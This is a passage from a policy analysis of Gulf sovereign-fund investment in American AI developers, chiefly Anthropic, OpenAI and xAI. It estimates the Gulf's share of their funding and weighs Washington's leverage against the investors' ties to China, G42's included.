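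Abu Dhabi probably gained most from the earlier sale. If MGX took over the Anthropic shares that ATIC bought from FTX, they account for about three quarters of MGX's reported gain on Anthropic. The founders had allowed this more lucrative purchase, which did nothing for the company's finances at the time.

Amodei wanted "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" to limit the investors' influence (quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Not 'Thrilled' About It*). Anthropic had used a similar approach with Bankman-Fried when it took FTX's money without giving it voting rights.

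Denying investors votes does not remove the "soft power" that Amodei thought they might still gain. If a company signs computing contracts expecting a large shareholder to invest again next year, the shareholder can ask for something in return, such as a local data centre, and the company will find it hard to refuse.

Anthropic's behaviour since then is weak evidence either way. It still criticised authoritarian governments in its May 2026 policy paper after taking MGX's money, but the paper left out the UAE, where Biddle reports that political dissidents face torture. A company worried about upsetting a shareholder might leave out the UAE, but so might any company writing about competition with China.

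Amodei's firmest limit was that Anthropic would not build data centres in the region, though it would take money from there. He wrote that it was "dangerous" to hand authoritarian governments key AI hardware, as Tangermann reports. The reasoning is that a government can seize or control chips on its own territory and use them to train or run models. Shares give it no computing power, and if it sold them to buy chips, American export rules would still limit how many it could buy.

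He also complained that the United States had "failed to prevent" a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by getting closer to the Middle East. This helps to explain why Anthropic moved when it did, since each developer that accepts Gulf money makes it harder for the others to refuse. Anthropic is still responsible for its own choice, but that pressure strengthens the case for a government rule that covers every developer.

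Amodei was more enthusiastic about selling to the region. He called this a "pure positive" so long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its rules on how customers use its models. A spokesperson took the same position publicly, telling Benzinga that Anthropic serves the Middle East "commercially, in line with our Usage Policy". That statement defends the sales, the least controversial part of the plan, but does not address the investment.

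Some of Anthropic's customers in the Gulf may also be its investors. Biddle reviewed internet records showing that G42 and MGX have configured their servers to let staff use Anthropic's tools. The records do not show how much either company uses the tools or for what, and a company can be a customer without owning shares. But if the UAE's security establishment did misuse Claude, Anthropic would have to enforce its rules against companies whose chairman also chairs one of Anthropic's shareholders.

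Amodei expected people to call the plan hypocritical, because he had written in a 2024 essay that democracies must be able to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". He told staff that the contrast would cause a "Comms Headache", which he blamed on commentators who he said were "always looking for hypocrisy" and understood little of the substance. Insulting the commentators does not answer the charge, but his distinction between shares and hardware partly does. Collecting profits from Anthropic does not let a monarchy set the terms on which anyone develops AI, though controlling a large share of the world's chips might.

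Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told Biddle that the Abu Dhabi stake suggests Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism rest more on "a cynical policy position" than on sincere belief. The memo is some evidence against this. Writing to his own employees, Amodei admitted the harm and gave up a form of cooperation he believed was helping his rivals. A company that opposed authoritarianism only for show would have had little reason to do that.

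### The investments that followed

In September 2025, QIA became the first of the two Gulf funds to appear in an Anthropic funding round. A person familiar with the deal told Semafor that the fund saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for businesses and in writing code (*Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round*, 2025). QIA thinks of large language models as basic infrastructure for other products, much like mobile networks. These are ordinary commercial reasons, consistent with the purely financial investor Amodei had described.

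MGX followed in February 2026, in a round that Anthropic said would fund "frontier research, product development and infrastructure expansions", as quoted in Combs's *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*. MGX invested again in May and wrote on social media that it was excited to support Anthropic's safety research, computing capacity and products, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026). QIA also joined the May round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*, although Anthropic had left QIA off its list of significant investors.

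Anthropic declined to comment when Biddle asked about its authoritarian investors that June. After the November listing, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" over safety and said that its stronger finances would help it keep to this. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports his message, which was about how fast to train and release models. His promise is not evidence that the company will resist pressure, but he was applying the memo's logic in reverse, since a company that needs investors less can more easily refuse them.

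### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI took money from Abu Dhabi before Anthropic sought it. MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024, nine months before Amodei's memo. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson, responding to Amodei's criticisms of the company, told Kantrowitz that the way it chooses partners, releases models and raises money had become "standard across the industry, including at Anthropic". The statement does not mention the Gulf, but it fits what happened with Gulf funding, since MGX owned shares in all three developers by early 2026.

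The appeal to industry practice is a weak defence. It shows only that OpenAI is no worse than its competitors, and they could all be making the same mistake. It also fits Amodei's description of a race in which each company's decision makes the next one easier. OpenAI and Anthropic differ more over hardware. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi data-centre project, so it has accepted the arrangement that Amodei called dangerous.

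OpenAI also has a stronger financial reason than Anthropic to keep its Gulf investors. Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 while OpenAI's losses deepened, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Until then it has to cover its losses with money from private investors and lenders, few of which can invest as much as a sovereign fund.

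Musk's xAI raised money from all three Gulf states in its last round before the merger with SpaceX. Humain presented its $3 billion investment as a way to become a significant shareholder, a more ambitious role than the passive one Amodei wanted for his investors. QIA sees language models as infrastructure, a view that applies to xAI as much as to Anthropic and would explain why it backed both.

Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have also been publicly closer to Gulf governments. Benzinga reports that both accompanied President Trump to the region in May 2025 for a meeting with the Saudi crown prince, and that no Anthropic executive attended. Two months later, Amodei told his staff that competitors gained a lot from such relationships.

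### How much of the capital came from the Gulf

Amodei's claim that Anthropic needed the money can be checked against the total it raised, which Mint puts at $141.1 billion from the company's founding to June 30, 2026. The Gulf share is uncertain because the funds have not published how much they invested, but MGX's reported profit gives a rough guide. The purchase of FTX's Anthropic shares does not count toward that share because the money went to FTX's creditors.

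In the scenario that best fits its profit, MGX paid Anthropic about $4.4 billion in the two rounds of 2026, or 3% of the total. MGX might instead have bought its earlier shares from Anthropic at the September 2025 price, which would add $2.6 billion and bring its contribution to $7 billion, or 5%.

QIA's contribution is harder to estimate, but it can be compared with that of GIC, Singapore's sovereign fund. GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion over three rounds, according to Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’*, and describes itself as one of Anthropic's largest investors. GIC co-led the February round while QIA appeared further down the list of investors, so QIA probably paid less. If QIA paid as much as GIC, and MGX paid the higher amount, the Gulf supplied $11.5 billion, or about 8% of everything Anthropic had raised.

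The table extends the calculation to Anthropic's listing and to the other developers.

| Developer and period | Total raised | Gulf money | Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, founding to June 2026 | $141.1bn | Estimated $4.4bn to $11.5bn | 3% to 8% |
| Anthropic, founding to November 2026 | About $246bn | The same, plus MGX's undisclosed purchase in the listing | 2% to 5% before that purchase |
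| xAI, last round before the merger | $20bn | $3bn from Humain, plus undisclosed amounts from MGX and QIA | At least 15% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 round | $122bn | Undisclosed | 8% if MGX invested $10bn |

The November total adds the $79.4 billion that Anthropic itself received from the listing and $26 billion from a simultaneous private share sale. The 8% figure for OpenAI is probably too high, because it uses the $10 billion that MGX plans to invest in a typical year across all its projects. The same amount would have been a quarter of OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025, when MGX's money may have mattered more.

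One Saudi company provided more than a seventh of xAI's round, and two other Gulf funds also invested. Replacing all three at short notice would have been much harder than replacing MGX at Anthropic. The merger with SpaceX then reduced xAI's dependence on them, because SpaceX raised $75 billion in its listing four months later.

For Anthropic, Amodei's claim looks wrong in hindsight. The company raised about $121 billion in the year after his memo. Even on the highest estimate of Gulf investment, about $110 billion came from elsewhere, more than the $100 billion he had hoped to find in the Gulf. Anthropic also had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026. It could have repaid Gulf investors $11.5 billion and still had over $100 billion.

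Much of the money came from the companies that sell Anthropic its computing power. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to add up to $20 billion, while Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has in turn promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports. These suppliers have far more leverage over Anthropic than MGX does. Investors that don't sell computing power make the company less dependent on them, which is a reasonable argument for a broad group of shareholders. It does not show that Anthropic needed Gulf investors, since GIC and the American investment firms serve the same purpose.

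### When a small share matters

A contribution of a few percent can matter more than its size suggests if it arrives at the right time. An AI developer has to order computing power long before it knows what its next models will earn. In February 2026 Amodei warned that if a company's growth forecast is off by just a year, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Spare cash protects against such an error, and a few billion dollars could have paid for several months of Anthropic's computing in mid-2026, when the company was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on it, according to Semafor.

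Additional investors can also raise a round's valuation, which lets the company sell a smaller stake for the same money. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* says that reports before the September 2025 round closed put the likely valuation at $170 billion. The final figure was $183 billion. At the lower valuation, Anthropic would have had to sell 7.6% of the company to raise $13 billion, instead of 7.1%. That extra half a percent is now worth billions of dollars, even after later share issues diluted it.

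QIA probably contributed little to that higher price. The round's reported target was originally $5 billion, but Anthropic raised it to $10 billion because of strong demand and then accepted $13 billion. Without QIA, other investors could very likely have taken its place. The round closed within two months of the memo, so Anthropic's difficulty in finding money was already easing when the first Gulf fund joined.

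A large early commitment can reassure other investors that a round will succeed, and bankers call the investor who makes it an anchor. The timing suggests that MGX did not play this role in Anthropic's February 2026 round, though it was named a co-lead. Bloomberg reported on February 10 that MGX was still in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars, by which time the round was set to exceed $20 billion. Anthropic announced the completed round two days later. GIC and the American firm Coatue led it and are more plausible anchors.

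The November listing left even less reason to think that Anthropic depended on the Gulf. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available. Investors often ask for more than they want in a popular offering, so true demand was lower, but Anthropic could have excluded every Gulf fund and still sold all its shares. The $26 billion private sale went entirely to technology companies. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* lists them as Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC.

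By then the benefit had shifted to the investors. Bankers told buyers that Anthropic would give existing backers priority in its listing, so buying earlier improved an investor's chance of getting shares. MGX, one of the buyers, needed Anthropic's cooperation more than Anthropic needed its money, which is nearly the opposite of what Amodei had feared.

### Anthropic's position in 2025 and 2026

It would be unfair to judge the memo only by what happened later. Anthropic's finances changed so much in sixteen months that the same sum of money had a very different cost:

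| | July 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised since founding | Nearly $20bn | About $246bn |
| Value of the company | $61.5bn, from the previous round | About $1.5tn at the listing price |
| Annual revenue at the current rate | Nearly $4.5bn | $81bn, as of October 31 |
| Share of the company sold to raise $10bn | 14% | 0.7% |

The revenue figure for 2026 comes from *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), and the last row is calculated from the valuations. In July 2025, a few large rounds at the old price would have left the founders and employees with a much smaller share of the company. Amodei could not be sure that the price would rise, so he had good reason to want as many potential investors as possible. His fear of running short was real at the time, but that does not settle whether he was justified in accepting money from governments he called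 dictatorships.

Need is a much weaker reason for Anthropic to accept any new Gulf investment. The company can issue shares on the stock market, and its revenue covers most of its costs. It had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, of which about $70.7 billion fell due within a year of September 30, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. That is less than the cash it held in June, before it raised another $105 billion in November. If its revenue or share price collapsed, it might seek large private investors again, and the Gulf funds would be among the few able to help.

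Gulf money may matter more to Anthropic's suppliers than to Anthropic itself. The company warned in its listing documents that some of its computing providers rely on outside financing to buy chips and build capacity, and that they might deliver late or deliver less if they lost it. MGX is also a large investor in computing providers. In October 2025 it joined a group that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centres, an American operator, for about $40 billion. The deal matters even if Aligned does not supply Anthropic, because developers compete for the same limited supply of computing power. A developer could refuse every Gulf shareholder and still depend on data centres that Gulf funds had paid for.

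## The case for binding the Gulf to the United States through investment

Supporters of Gulf investment argue that the Gulf states will fund someone's AI, so the money should go to American companies, and that a government with large American holdings has reason to keep its distance from China. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said he wanted the Gulf states to be "the piggy bank for US AI" rather than for Chinese infrastructure, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*.

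### Where the money would go instead

Sacks predicted that if the United States rejected the Gulf states, they would turn to China and create "a Huawei Belt and Road", meaning a group of countries that run their AI on Chinese equipment. In January 2026 he gave the commercial reasoning, saying that the companies with the biggest "ecosystems" win (The National, 2026). An ecosystem is the customers, suppliers and programmers who build on the same chips and software. Each new member makes it more useful to the others, so a rich region that joined China's would strengthen it and weaken the American one. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, adds that the Gulf could supply AI services to Asia and Africa, so its choice of technology would matter well beyond the region.

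This is a better argument for selling chips than for selling shares. A government that can't buy American chips might buy Huawei's, but a fund that can't buy shares in Anthropic has no close substitute. Semafor's *War or peace, Gulf wealth funds keep investing* argues that Gulf investors will not move tens of billions of dollars to foreign competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI "because they don't exist". That is too strong, since China has serious AI developers, but the most valuable AI companies are American. Gulf funds would therefore probably want these shares even if Washington did nothing to attract them, and Washington could attach conditions without losing much of the money.

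The argument that investing in the United States will distance Gulf funds from China depends on what those funds could lose. Washington can block a disloyal investor's next deal, order it to sell its American holdings or, in an extreme case, freeze its assets. A fund therefore risks more by helping a Chinese company obtain American technology if it already owns a lot in the United States and hopes to buy more.

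### The America First Investment Policy

Trump made this reasoning official in the White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), a memorandum to his cabinet dated February 21. He wrote that investment from allies and partners, some of which have "tremendous sovereign wealth funds", serves the national interest. In sensitive businesses, however, restrictions on foreign investors would ease only "in proportion to their verifiable distance and independence" from China's methods of acquiring technology.

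He also ordered a "fast-track" review for investors from specified allied and partner countries, provided they avoid partnering with foreign adversaries. The memorandum lists these as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela. This order led to the Known Investor Program, a planned scheme for vetting frequent investors before they file a deal. The law firm Debevoise expected the condition on adversaries to make some investors cut their Chinese holdings (Debevoise's *Trump's America First Investment Policy* (2025)). G42 had announced its divestment from China a year earlier, so American pressure could work without the memorandum.

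Trump did not define "partnering". The term could mean owning a few shares in a Chinese retailer or running a data centre with Huawei, so a fund can't easily tell which of its Chinese investments would disqualify it from the fast track.

The condition also has little force for the kind of passive stake that Anthropic's chief executive said he wanted to sell. Under the memorandum, passive investments are welcome "from all foreign persons", whatever their links to China, so an investor who wants only profits gains little by cutting those links. The policy puts more pressure on investors who also want something else, such as quick approval to buy whole companies. The main reason to think the condition could affect MGX and its partners is that they want other things too, including American chips.

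### What the Gulf governments want

Gulf officials mostly describe the investments as preparation for a time when oil earns less. *Saudi Crown Prince says $1tn US investment pledge fits kingdom's business strategy* (Fitzgerald, 2025) reports that when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised Saudi Arabia's pledge in November 2025, he called it part of the kingdom's long-term business strategy, despite lower oil prices. According to Asianet Newsable, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that his country was moving from relying on energy to going "all in" on American technology. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) includes the view that the Gulf states see AI as a matter of economic survival because they will lose geopolitical leverage as the world burns less oil and gas.

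They also want access to technology. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a "Two-Way Investment Street", a single bargain in which Emirati companies buy advanced American chips for use at home and Emirati funds help pay for computing and power in the United States.

Security is also part of the bargain. Al Otaiba called the UAE's investment pledge "firm" after the Iran war began, and said closer economic ties would send a message to "those who seek to destabilize the region" (UAE Preferred's *UAE's $1.4T US Investment Accelerating, Says Ambassador Al Otaiba*). Saudi Arabia raised its pledge the same day it signed a defence agreement with the United States and an AI memorandum that gives it access to leading American systems.

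These investment ties do not require the Gulf states to break with Beijing, and being "all in" on American AI seems to leave room for Chinese technology elsewhere in the state. Axios noted in 2025 that the UAE and China remained close economic partners and kept military ties. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* found that a UAE government services platform ran on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud, and that Huawei was helping the Saudi government build a data platform.

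The war has given Gulf governments another reason to keep their options open. Iran struck the UAE, the Gulf state most openly aligned with the United States and Israel, harder than its more cautious neighbours. Joseph Farsakh writes in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* that advisers in the region now ask whether alignment made their countries safer or made them targets. He expects Gulf governments to seek more independence but doubts that they will move their technology investments. If he is right, the money can stay in America while the governments' loyalty weakens, so the investments are not reliable evidence of loyalty.

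### The pledges

The UAE made its pledge in March 2025, after MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, met Trump in the Oval Office. He had brought the heads of the country's largest sovereign funds with him, according to the White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025). Saudi Arabia and Qatar followed during Trump's tour of the region in May. The three pledges now add up to $3.6 trillion:

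| State | Amount | What the state promised | For scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | $1.4tn over ten years | An "investment framework" | $140bn a year, four times the UAE's entire direct investment in the US as of 2023 |
| Qatar | $1.2tn | An "economic exchange", with a separate plan for its sovereign fund to invest $500bn | QIA had $524bn in total in 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | $600bn in May 2025, raised to almost $1tn in November | Investment, in a package that includes many American exports | PIF is worth about $925bn |

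The UAE's May 2025 agreement contains the most specific promise about AI. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised to build, finance or invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to America's and to stop American technology from reaching third parties. An outsider could check the data centre promise by comparing the capacity of the centres in each country.

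Much of the rest is not investment in the United States. The same announcement includes $14.5 billion that Etihad Airways will spend on Boeing aircraft, and an Amazon cloud project expected to benefit the UAE's own digital economy by $181 billion. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute told Fox News that "investment" in the Saudi case "really means purchases like aircraft, tanks, even computer chips".

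The law firm Steptoe reviewed, line by line, the $9.49 trillion that the Commerce Department attributes to all of Trump's investment diplomacy. It could classify at most $4.12 trillion as investment directed at the United States and connect only $217.7 billion of new spending to named projects. These totals cover all countries, so the Gulf's share is smaller.

The Saudi, Emirati and Qatari pledges to invest in the United States are not binding. In January 2026, Gregory Auclair and Adnan Mazarei of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a think tank that favours free trade, concluded that Saudi Arabia could fund its pledge with some difficulty, but that the UAE and Qatar might have to borrow (Daily Herald's *Top US trading partners pledged to invest $5 trillion in America*).

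### The money that has arrived

Official statistics show far smaller sums. Foreign investors from all countries spent $232.2 billion to buy, start or expand American businesses in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *New Foreign Direct Investment in the United States, 2025* (2026). The three Gulf pledges together equal more than fifteen years of spending at that rate. Only $13.8 billion of the 2025 total went into new or expanded businesses, and the rest bought existing ones. Japan, Germany and Canada were the largest investors, so no Gulf state can have spent more than Canada's $23.5 billion. That is a sixth of what the UAE would need to invest each year to meet its pledge on an even schedule.

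This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Gulf funds, because direct investment leaves out small shareholdings, such as MGX's purchases of OpenAI and Anthropic shares. The consultancy Global SWF does count such purchases when sovereign funds make them. According to its figures, the seven largest Gulf funds put $70 billion into the United States in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024 (Martin, 2026, *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets*).

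PIF's purchase of Electronic Arts accounts for $29 billion of that. The official figures for 2025 evidently exclude the deal, which would have put Saudi Arabia ahead of Germany. Even without the deal, the funds invested more than in 2024. MGX is not one of the seven funds, so the total probably understates Gulf spending on AI. Global SWF's managing director said it was unclear how much of the increase was due to Trump and how much to the appeal of AI.

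The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) says that a progress report showed the country "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets", but gives neither the targets nor the amount invested. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, MGX's vice-chairman and a senior government official, met the American commerce secretary in June 2026 to review the report. If the first-year target was close to $140 billion, the UAE alone would have had to invest about twice as much as all seven Gulf funds did in 2025. Either the target was much lower or the report counts large sums beyond the funds' own money, such as private companies' spending and partners' capital.

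The war has slowed Gulf investment less than many people expected. In March 2026 a Gulf official told Reuters that three of the region's four largest economies were reviewing their investments and might reverse some pledges, though the UAE said its plans had not changed (Reuters, *UAE says no change to investment plans*). By October, Global SWF was forecasting that Gulf funds would invest $136 billion in 2026, their second-highest total on record. Nearly half of their investment went to the United States (Martin, 2026, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*), down from 59% in 2025, but the dollar amount may end up about the same.

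The case for binding the Gulf can hold even if investment falls short of the pledged $3.6 trillion, because it depends on the Gulf states owning assets they would hate to lose, and even a tenth of that sum would be a great deal to lose. The type of asset matters more than the amount. Steptoe points out that a fund could pay for an American project by selling US government bonds it already owns, which would bring in little new capital. But the swap would still bind the fund more tightly, because it can sell bonds in minutes and may need years to sell a power plant. Shares in Anthropic and SpaceX are now closer to bonds in this respect, since their owners can sell them on the stock market once any restrictions that followed the listings have expired.

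### Dependence in both directions

The main objection is that investment also gives Washington something to lose. Suppose a fund owns $25 billion of American AI shares, roughly the value of MGX's stake in Anthropic on the company's first day of trading. The fund believes there is a 40% chance that Washington would take the shares away if the fund made a forbidden deal with a Chinese company. The expected cost of the deal is then $10 billion. If the fund doubles its holdings to $50 billion, and Washington becomes so anxious to keep the money that the chance of punishment falls to 20%, the expected cost is still $10 billion. If the chance falls below 20%, the larger investment deters the fund less than the smaller one did.

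In practice, penalties are usually milder than this. If the president orders an investor to sell, the investor still receives the price of the shares and loses only later gains. Losing access to future deals or to chips would probably hurt a Gulf fund more, so Washington's leverage depends heavily on its willingness to refuse future requests.

That willingness is open to doubt. Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from more than $55 billion in 2016 to about $3.8 billion in 2025, while AI created an "extraordinary need for capital", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Trump has also claimed personal credit for the pledges, so a public dispute with a large investor would embarrass him.

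The administration's threats to countries over their pledges have been about money rather than China. A White House spokesman said in January 2026 that Trump could revisit tariffs on countries that "renege on their commitments". A later Peterson Institute report, described in Madhyamam's *Iran war puts 3 Gulf nations under economic strain*, warned that slow delivery on pledges could bring strong pressure from the White House. Officials who judge the relationship by how much is invested will find it hard to enforce a security condition that reduces investment.

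The Iran war tested the opposite worry, that Gulf governments could use their money to steer American policy. An adviser to one of them told the Financial Times in March that the prospect of a pullback in investment had caught the White House's attention, according to Siasat's *Gulf states weigh pulling investments from US, as war impacts budget*. The Financial Times suggested that this might push Trump towards diplomacy. But Washington had not meaningfully consulted Gulf governments before the strikes began, according to CSIS. The Strait of Hormuz, through which they ship much of their oil and gas, was still closed to normal traffic that autumn (Belbagi, *What the US-GCC summit means for regional security*).

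Their pledges thus gave them little say over a war that damaged their own economies, though they might still have influence over smaller matters. Dropping an inquiry into a Chinese business partner would be far easier for an American official than ending a war, and few voters would notice.

### Signs of who gained leverage

Friendly statements are poor evidence because they cost so little. In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI and its supply chains, and Al Otaiba spoke of "strong safeguards" and "shared standards" in Al Otaiba (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the United Arab Emirates*. A government that meant to keep all its Chinese partners could have done the same. Better evidence would come from decisions in which one side gives up something it wants:

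| Decision | Sign that Washington gained leverage | Sign that the investors did |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese cloud services in Gulf governments | The governments replace them at their own expense | They keep them and still receive American approvals |
| Investment in Chinese chips and AI | Gulf funds accept limits like those on American investors | They keep investing while enjoying faster review |
| The UAE's matching promise | Washington withholds approvals if the American data centres fall behind | Approvals continue regardless |
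| A proven breach of security terms | Washington suspends approvals or orders a sale | Washington quietly loosens the terms |

Lawfare proposed that Washington demand the changes in the first two rows of the table, though it considered a full Gulf break with Chinese AI unrealistic. Washington would also need a way to detect breaches. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found significant gaps in the oversight of the Gulf deals.

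The Commerce Department's decision in July 2026 to move the UAE into its most trusted export category could mean that either the United States or the UAE had gained leverage. The UAE may have earned the change by tightening its controls, or Washington may have wanted to please a large investor. The department could help settle the question by publishing what the UAE had to do to qualify and what would make it lose the status.

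## How close the investors are to China

The best-documented links between Gulf state money and Chinese technology involve two companies that are not known to own shares in any frontier developer: G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco. They matter because G42 co-founded MGX and shares its chairman, and because the Saudi state controls both Aramco and Humain. The dispute is largely about whether one state company's Chinese ties make its sister companies a risk.

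The evidence varies a lot in quality. Some purchases and contracts are on the public record, and named officials have made accusations that go beyond those records. The most serious claims come from anonymous sources describing intelligence that no government has published.

### G42's business with China

Peng Xiao, who runs G42 and sits on MGX's board, worked with Chinese companies before G42 took its present form. In 2015 he led the AI unit of DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company. Many of his staff came from China, and the unit agreed with Huawei to develop AI for city surveillance. American prosecutors found that DarkMatter had used former US intelligence hackers to monitor the UAE's political opponents, activists and journalists. DarkMatter largely broke up after an FBI investigation in 2019, and Xiao's unit developed into today's G42. A Wall Street Journal investigation of July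 2026 reported this history, as summarised in SBS's *미 CIA, 'AI 패권' 작전…UAE 기업의 '중국 유착 의혹' 비밀조사*.

Huawei also sold equipment to G42, which says it has since removed about $150 million worth. A tie to Huawei is more worrying than a tie to most Chinese companies because Huawei develops AI itself. Bradsher and Satariano report in *Huawei is becoming more indispensable for China's AI* that Huawei's Ascend chips are China's leading alternative to Nvidia's. They also report that an American jury found Huawei guilty of stealing trade secrets, a verdict the company rejects.

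G42's other Chinese partnerships were mostly in health. In 2020 it ran a Covid vaccine trial with the state drug company Sinopharm, formed a joint venture with Sinopharm to make the vaccine for the Middle East, and announced a Covid testing laboratory with the genetics company BGI, The Wire China reported. In March 2023 it partnered with BGI again, on a programme to sequence Emiratis' genomes, according to the Washington Institute. That same month the US Commerce Department added BGI subsidiaries to its Entity List, a trade blacklist of organisations that can receive American technology only under licence. The department thought BGI's genetic data might help the Chinese government with surveillance.

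The purchase of most interest to the AI developers was G42's stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. G42's investment fund, 42XFund, had bought more than $100 million of ByteDance shares at a valuation of about $220 billion, according to Gulf Business' *Abu Dhabi’s G42 buys ByteDance stake at $220bn valuation* (2023). A $100 million stake would be about 0.05% of ByteDance, far too little to give G42 any influence.

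G42 does not dispute that it had Chinese partners. Its *Statement on the New York Times article* calls such partnerships standard practice for a global technology business and denies any connection to China's government or military. The company also says that since 2022 its strategy in "advanced technologies" has been to align fully with American partners and not engage with Chinese companies. The March 2023 BGI agreement appears to conflict with that strategy, unless genome sequencing does not count as an advanced technology.

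### The accusations from Washington

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, questioned the UAE's Sheikh Tahnoon in 2023 about G42's work with Huawei and other Chinese firms, before American officials' concern about the company was public. Officials feared that G42 could pass advanced American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder.

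In a letter dated January 3, 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told the commerce secretary that G42 "works extensively" with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024). He asked the department to consider putting G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, and to explain by February 2 any decision to leave one off. About four weeks before the letter, G42 had promised to stop using Chinese hardware suppliers.

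Gallagher relied on news reports and on documents that the House Select Committee on the CCP had reviewed. He warned that American technology was at "significant risk for diversion" to Chinese affiliates of G42, but he did not identify a case in which this had happened. The committee's summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), adds that Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI were exposed to Chinese theft through their business with G42. That warning concerns commercial partnerships, which can involve sharing technology, rather than shareholdings.

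### G42's promises and the transfer to Lunate

G42 made its promise in December 2023, when Xiao told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2023). Two months later, 42XFund told the newspaper that it had withdrawn completely from its investments in China, according to DailyAI's *Abu Dhabi-based AI firm G42 cuts ties with Chinese firms* (2024).

Bloomberg (2024) reported in July that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over the management of 42XFund, according to people familiar with the matter. The same people said the fund had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. If they were right, the fund's claim of a complete withdrawal was wrong or at least misleading. Lunate declined to comment, and 42XFund did not respond.

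Lunate is a unit of International Holding Company, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owns most of International Holding Company and is also the parent of G42, so Lunate's purchase moved the Chinese assets from one part of his business empire to another. It is not publicly known whether Lunate still has them.

In 2023, G42 reached a secret agreement with the Biden administration to pivot away from China. Neither side has published the terms, and Bloomberg found it unclear what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets. The transfer to Lunate would be allowed if G42 had agreed only to hold no Chinese shares itself, but it would break an agreement to reduce Sheikh Tahnoon's interest in Chinese technology.

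G42's health partnerships also seem to have continued after the pledge. In November 2024 the Israeli security institute INSS (2024) wrote that the company still had connections with BGI, Sinopharm and the internet company Tencent. This need not contradict Xiao, whose promise was about hardware suppliers, but it shows that G42 had not cut all its ties to China.

### Microsoft's investment

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, after Xiao pledged to reduce G42's presence in China. According to The Jerusalem Post, the deal included a binding security framework that the companies developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

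The Biden administration saw the deal as a way to displace Huawei. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, called working with Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei "generally a positive development". But some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would separate entirely from China, and two House committee chairmen asked for a classified briefing that July.

The framework gives Washington more protection than a promise from Xiao would, because an American company has a contract to enforce and a director who can ask questions. But Microsoft has $1.5 billion invested in G42, so it would lose money by exposing a serious breach. There is also no sign that the agreement, which concerns G42, covers Lunate or MGX. Smith can ask what happened to G42's Huawei servers, but his seat on G42's board gives him no right to see what MGX learns from OpenAI or Anthropic.

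### The intelligence claims

The most serious allegation is that technology from G42 helped the Chinese military. American spy agencies obtained intelligence to this effect in 2022, according to *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed* (Sevastopulo, 2025) in the Financial Times. Six people familiar with the intelligence said China had used the technology to extend the range of air-to-air missiles, which would give its fighter jets an advantage over American ones. Two of them said the technology had reached Huawei, and two said it included software to optimise the missiles' flight.

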